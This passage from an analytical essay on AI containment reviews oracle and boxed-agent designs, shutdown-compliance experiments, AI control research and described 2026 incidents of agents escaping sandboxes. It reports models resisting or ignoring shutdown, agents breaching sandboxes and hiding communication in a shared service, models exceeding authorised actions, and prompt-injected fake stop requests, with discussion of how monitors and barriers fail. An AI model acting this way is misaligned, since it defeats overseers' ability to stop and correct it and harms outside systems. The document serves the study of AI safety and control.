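The first assumption makes the agent impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes pass before the agent becomes safe. For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make plans there, it will learn that an open door ends its rewards.

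Even a safe BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. It could also threaten to cause harm outside the box unless the operator gives it the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

*MONA* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The agent has no reason to learn a multi-step scheme that the overseer doesn't understand, because those steps earn no extra approval. It may still learn to cheat in a single step.

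### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows an answer that would get it released. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic scorer then waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

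R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F.

In their example, an oracle forecasts company profits, and investors react to the forecasts. One company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees the forecast. If people see a forecast of o, the profit will be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would forecast 10.5, because publishing that number makes it true (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. Once investors see that forecast, the company makes 7.8, so the forecast is wrong, but the oracle didn't choose it for its effect on investors.

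Now suppose that an erasure has a probability of 1%, that the score is 100 − (F − o)², and that an answer without a forecast scores 0. A forecast of 6 has an expected reward of 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with about 0.8 for a forecast of 10.5. A plea for release has an expected reward of 0. Nobody reads the plea if there is an erasure, and without an erasure the oracle earns nothing even if the reader agrees.

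The scorer has to be safe from manipulation. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A machine has to be able to check the answers. For example, people can ask whether a medical treatment works only if they are willing to test it after every erasure.

### The same designs without a maximizer

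These guarantees rely on the AI to reject options that would leave it worse off, which a satisficer may not do. In the example with the off switch and full compensation, leaving the switch alone is worth 100 to the AI and disabling it is worth 90. A satisficer with a threshold of 80 accepts either, and if it picks at random, it disables the switch half the time. In BoMAI's room, a satisficer that needs a total reward of only 3 might talk the operator into leaving early if that would give it 3.2.

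A system of trained habits may try to escape even if the attempt earns it nothing. It might apply its routine for getting around obstacles to a locked door or a shutdown notice. A chatbot in BoMAI's room might beg the operator to open the door without wanting anything, just as LaMDA could describe a fear of being turned off. The lost rewards would matter only if further training weakened the habit.

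Tests of how models respond to stop requests show something similar. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of coding agents and ran 63,000 tests of how seven current models responded. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. In the set with the lowest rate, about half of the noncompliant responses gave no reason. Kimi K3 once confirmed that a request was genuine but put off stopping because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. It also took a budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to work faster.

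The models sometimes ignored the stop request, but far less often than an agent that cared only about finishing its task would have. A maximizer correctly compensated for stopping would have stopped every time. The models' mixed behavior is what one would expect of systems with competing habits. However, ignoring a stop request is much less serious than breaking out of a box, and the models' stated reasons may not be the real ones.

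The counterfactual oracle keeps part of its guarantee. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the oracle was a small neural network that did no planning. It learned only from erasures, so training couldn't reward an answer for its effect on readers. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the method doesn't need a utility function and can use a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence. Such a system wouldn't learn to manipulate its readers in this phase of training, but it might have learned to earlier.

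| Design | Maximizer with the intended objective | System of trained habits |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Doesn't resist shutdown, but may still try to escape | Has no utility function to edit, and may ignore a stop request |
| Boxed myopic agent | Eventually has no use for the outside world | May ask for the door to open, though this ends its rewards |
| Counterfactual oracle | Answers as if nobody will read it | Learns no manipulation from its readers, but may already have the habit |

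An agent can also lack a reason to resist shutdown without being a full maximizer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes simple agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between short and long games while collecting as many coins as possible in the time available. These agents violate completeness, and they have no reason to prolong a game by resisting shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent picks the short game as often as the long one even when the long one offers far more coins.

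### If training produces a different objective

A maximizer loses its advantage if its objective isn't the one its designers intended. BoMAI avoids this problem because its objective is written into its program, but nobody can run that program. Developers of practical systems have to train an objective into them and can't directly see which one the system learned. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post, argues that training is unlikely by default to produce an oracle that ignores its own influence on the world, and that nobody knows how to make this outcome more likely.

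*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the counting of reward functions to this case. Of the functions that would have led to the best behaviour in training, most favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation where an agent can shut down or go to many other states. Thorstad objects, as he did to the earlier theorems, that the functions aren't all equally likely.

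A maximizer with the wrong objective is also hard to correct, since it has a reason to deceive programmers who want to change its goal. Soares and colleagues add that penalizing deception gives the maximizer a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

Developers can often change habits by retraining a model or even rewording its instructions. OpenAI found that break-ins fell sharply with the instructions its customers get. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.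 Similarly, on one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of stop requests when it couldn't check who had sent them, but complied with all of them when it could.

But if instructions can change a system's behaviour so easily, an attacker can change it too. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read, and the agents had no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests, and Fable 5 obeyed one. A hidden instruction to leave the sandbox might work the same way. Behaviour that is rare in one setting can also be much more common in another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of genuine requests on one set of tasks and 11.7% on another.

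### How sure would the keepers have to be?

Whether a maximizer is easier to contain depends on how sure its keepers are of its objective and how often they notice failed escape attempts. Suppose a maximizer with the intended objective never tries to escape, while one with any other objective waits until it has a 90% chance of success. Suppose also that the keepers notice half of all failed attempts and fix the box after the first one they notice. A maximizer with the wrong objective then escapes before they notice a failure about 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for a habit system whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success. The maximizer is therefore safer only if the keepers are at least 98% sure that it has the intended objective. If they notice only one failure in 20, the habit system escapes first about 17% of the time, and they need to be only about 83% sure.

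Nobody today can justify 98% confidence in the objective of a trained system. For now, a system of habits is therefore easier to contain than a maximizer, as long as its operators monitor it closely and repair the box promptly. That would change if someone could build a capable maximizer and verify that its objective covers only the current episode.

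## How do today's sandboxing and control efforts answer the old objections?

Developers today mostly accept the old objections about superintelligence, but set a lower standard for current models. They try to show that a particular model, behind particular safeguards, is unlikely to do serious damage, not that escape is impossible, and they fix the sandbox when it fails. They can do this without knowing whether the model maximizes anything, but only while people can still measure how capable it is.

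### A hostile model of limited skill

AI control is research on keeping AI use safe even if the model is working against its developers. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares it to company security. A careful company can't be sure that every employee is loyal, so it sets up its systems to limit the harm a few disloyal ones could do. Redwood Research wants AI developers to treat their models the same way. Alignment is the attempt to make sure the model isn't hostile, and control is a second line of defence in case that fails.

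Redwood's hostile model, the "schemer", is close to the old maximizer. It chooses the actions that give it the best chance of eventually seizing power and hides this from its developers. Control researchers therefore grant the motive and concealment premises for the sake of argument and dispute the ability premise. Testers look for the most damaging thing the model could do and estimate how likely it would be to succeed. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that the research organisation FAR.AI held with Redwood, says this "turns safety into a capabilities question". Researchers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its motives.

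A safety analysis that assumes the worst motive also covers systems with other motives or none. Let p(b) be the probability that behaviour b causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it. By this measure, an incoherent system is no more dangerous than a schemer with the same skill. If p(b) is at most 1% for everything the model can do, the risk is also at most 1% for a model that chooses among those behaviours by habit or at random, because an average can't exceed the highest value in it.

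Testers check only the behaviours they think of, and they are looking for deliberate attacks. *ControlConf 2026* describes work by Alex Mallen of Redwood on "fitness seekers", AIs that mainly aim for a good score on their current task and are often easy to satisfy. One risk is that they do careless work on tasks that are hard to check, which a search for attacks could easily miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked more like fitness seekers than schemers.

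If tests indicate a less than 1% chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, Redwood Research thinks the real chance is probably 5% to 20%, because the tests may have failed. If there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming, the overall risk is 0.5% to 2%, compared with less than 0.1% based on the tests alone.

Redwood also counts it as a success if developers catch a schemer in the act before it causes a catastrophe, because they would then be far more likely to shut it down. OpenAI's response to an incident in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they would. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to agents using a shared software service as a message board and as a route into the network. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

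### Two standards

Laboratories' own risk reports make limited claims. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models from the summer of 2025 do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help. Anthropic's April 2026 report focuses on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and considers the risk that an AI misuses its access inside an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research. An AI could do such damage without leaving the organisation's computers, so this threat is broader than escape from a box.

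The table compares this approach with the classic argument.

| | Classic case against boxing | AI control and risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | A superintelligence that wants to get out and hides it | A model that may be hostile, with limited skill that testers can measure |
| Standard | No possible escape | A low estimated risk of serious harm |
| Evidence | Arguments, thought experiments and role-plays | Tests of ability, attacks designed by testers, monitoring and past incidents |
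| What one failure means | Possibly a disaster with no chance of recovery | An incident to investigate, then repairs, if people catch it in time |
| Models covered | Any system far more capable than people | One model or generation, with the safeguards it was tested behind |

The two columns are compatible, because someone can believe both that no box would hold a superintelligence and that a well-monitored sandbox makes this year's model much safer. They would conflict only if a developer used evidence about this year's model to argue that a superintelligence would be safe.

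### What sandboxes are built to stop

Much of the research on sandboxes has little to do with schemers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers about the boundary between an AI agent and the machine it runs on. These papers deal with problems such as tools that carry malicious instructions in their descriptions, permissions that outlast the job they were for, and web pages that change between the moment an agent checks them and the moment it acts. The attacker is often an outsider who wants to use the agent as a tool, much as the owner of Lampson's tax program used the program.

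Some of this work treats the model as an untrusted component. Rashidi explains that even a perfectly aligned model can take a dangerous action if the surrounding system doesn't limit what it can do, and that an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if that system blocks the action. Isolation limits the damage whatever the cause. A sandbox that keeps an agent away from a company's passwords works whether the agent is pursuing a long-term plan, trying to raise its score, or following instructions on a web page.

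Isolation can't stop an agent from misusing access it has been given. One of the surveyed studies measured how often coding agents given harmless tasks went beyond what the user had asked. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent's permissions allowed all of these actions, and Rashidi found no access-control paper that addresses the problem.

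The barriers are also weaker than their designers' tests suggest. The isolation and access-control papers in the survey all report success against attacks that their own authors constructed. Researchers who collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had posted on GitHub found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants demonstrated flaws in all three coding agents that the organisers had chosen as targets.

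The old claim that every box has flaws therefore holds for current products, but a flaw is dangerous only if something finds and uses it. Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used several mistakes in how staff set up the sandboxes, without compromising any outside system.

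### Repairs after the escapes

The incidents of 2026 led both companies to stop some of their work. Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it began reviewing transcripts and found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI blocked the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model that caused most of the damage.

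OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

OpenAI had tested its old sandbox before the escape. The weak point was the software service that agents used to install packages, which could reach the internet. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. It now requires risky code to run in stronger sandboxes, and restricts network access both at the sandbox and in the computers around it.

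How much protection several barriers add depends mostly on whether they fail independently. If each of three barriers fails against one attempt in 100, and the failures are independent, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if one attempt in 1,000 finds a weakness that disables all three, about one in 1,000 gets through, and adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. A service that every sandbox shares can easily be such a weakness.

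OpenAI also extended its monitoring, so that automated monitors now check all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. When the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff traced the warning to the agents but saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

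Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the way each test environment was set up. It added a program that watches for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test its less restricted models to work without internet access by default, and to check this before every evaluation.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused real websites, some run by government agencies, in tests unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic responded by extending its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access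 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic has tested its new blocking tools on the cases it reported, and they stopped every one.

That result and OpenAI's estimate have the same weakness as the sandbox papers in Rashidi's survey, which is that the defenders already knew the attacks. Both are good evidence that the same incident won't happen again, but the next model may try an attack the defenders don't know about.

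Some of the repairs address the model's reasons for escaping. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before setting it, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false. OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. These measures suit systems that try to escape when an obstacle blocks their task. They would do little about a maximizer with a lasting goal in the outside world, which would have a reason to escape however easy its task was.

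### "They won't"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that what companies actually do has made the debate about boxes moot. On their If Anyone Builds It page, they answer the question of whether developers can just keep an AI in a box with "They won't." An AI that can browse the web and read its user's email makes more money than one that can't. Companies train their models on internet-connected machines and let them run code, within limits that regularly fail. The models have too many interactions for people to monitor them all. A company that held its AI back would lose to a more reckless one, much as Vinge predicted in 1993.

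Escapes from OpenAI's former test environment support the old objections. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility", since some tasks needed web pages or software packages. The agents got out through a service meant to make them useful. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over this service, and OpenAI shut it down. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7, and a day later agents had reached the internet again.

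Since then, however, both companies have made substantial sacrifices to isolate and watch their models. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the investigation of the attack used another $4 million to $15 million of computing. Anthropic had begun earlier, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new features. In October it gave up some public tests or moved them offline.

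"They won't" is therefore too strong as a description of training and testing in late 2026. It is more accurate for products, which people buy because they can act on real files and accounts. It may also become true of laboratories again if competition makes the restrictions harder to maintain. One hypothesis presented at *ControlConf 2026* was that the shortage of laboratories willing to trade capability for safety is greater than the shortage of safety techniques. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have hacking skills at the level OpenAI's safety framework calls critical.

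Yudkowsky and Soares add that a box wouldn't work even if developers used one. They rely on the usefulness premise that a perfectly sealed AI is useless, and that getting any use from it means giving up the safety.

But a developer can isolate an agent for some jobs and leave it online for others. A company might have 1,000 jobs for an agent, of which only 100 need the internet. If the chance of a serious incident is 1 in 10,000 for a job done online and 1 in 1,000,000 for a job done in a closed sandbox, running every job online carries about a 10% chance of at least one incident. Moving the 900 jobs that don't need the internet into closed sandboxes lowers that to about 1%, and all the work still gets done. Redwood Research describes the general aim as limiting what a model can reach while giving up as little usefulness as possible.

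Isolating an AI also limits its usefulness less when people can easily check its output. For example, a simple program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so people don't need to trust whoever wrote it. A sealed AI that could send out only such proofs would be very useful to mathematicians, and it would have a much narrower channel to the world than one that designs machines for people to build.

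The reply by Yudkowsky and Soares is strongest for work that nobody can check, such as the inventions that Alice builds without fully understanding them. Cutting off internet access doesn't make those inventions safe, because the danger is in the designs the developers asked for. How much safety partial isolation provides therefore depends on how well people can follow the AI's work.

### Where measurement stops

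A low escape rate measured on one model is very weak evidence about a more skilled model. If a model tries to escape 1,000 times and fails every time, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.3%, but a more skilled model's chance could be higher.

A simple curve makes the problem visible. Let a be the model's skill and d the difficulty of the easiest way out, and suppose that the chance of escape in one attempt is

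P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

The keepers test a model with a skill of 3. If d is 10, each attempt has about a 0.09% chance of success, so the keepers have a 40% chance of seeing no escapes in 1,000 attempts. If d is 20, they will almost certainly see none. Seeing no escapes is therefore only weak evidence that d is 20 rather than 10. The company then puts a model with a skill of 13 in the same box. It escapes on 95% of attempts if d is 10, and on about 0.09% if d is 20.

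Something similar happened at OpenAI, though a single number can't capture real skill and nobody knows the shape of the curve. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox kept them from posting a result to a public site, but a more persistent model found a way through after an hour. Tests on the earlier models would have made that sandbox look secure.

Advocates of control accept this limit. Redwood Research writes that its approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". Its tests are reliable only if the testers are at least as good as the model at finding attacks, and the safeguards depend on people and weaker AIs whose judgement is also limited. Redwood wants to control the first AIs that could greatly reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth criticizes control research because most of it isn't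 meant to carry over to more powerful AI.

Control may also be enough for only a short time. Several talks at *ControlConf 2026* used a forecast with a 25% chance of superintelligence by mid-2029. Some methods could fail sooner, particularly those that rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement conceding that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the two OpenAI researchers who wrote it, were discussing alignment methods that depend on human supervision, but monitoring a boxed AI depends on it too.

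Using AIs as guards might overcome the limit. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards improve along with the systems they contain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that these helpers might approve bad actions or deliberately leave weaknesses in place. To plot this together, they would need a shared aim, which separate copies of an incoherent system may not have. But helpers that tend to go along with other agents could have the same effect without plotting, and OpenAI's agents cooperated with strangers in July.

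The limit on these tests comes from the model's capability, and it would remain even if no AI ever maximized anything. Redwood's tests find the highest p(b) among the behaviours that testers can discover, but the risk depends on the highest p(b) among the behaviours that the model can carry out. The test result is a fair guide to that second value while the testers are better attackers than the model. Once the model is better, it may have ways out that never appeared in any test, however it selects them.

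A maximizer with modest skill is safer to box than a heuristic system with superhuman hacking skill. A puzzle-solving AI that attempts an escape with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success is strongly driven to get out, but its keepers can measure those odds, watch for failed attempts and fix the box. The heuristic system may have no goal of escaping, but if a failed download triggers its routine for getting around obstacles, it could get out through a flaw that no tester was able to find.

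Motive still affects how often a very capable system would use such a flaw. A maximizer might use it as soon as doing so served its goal, and an incoherent system perhaps once in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a company that runs the incoherent system a million times a day should expect about ten attempts daily to use a flaw that its tests had never found.
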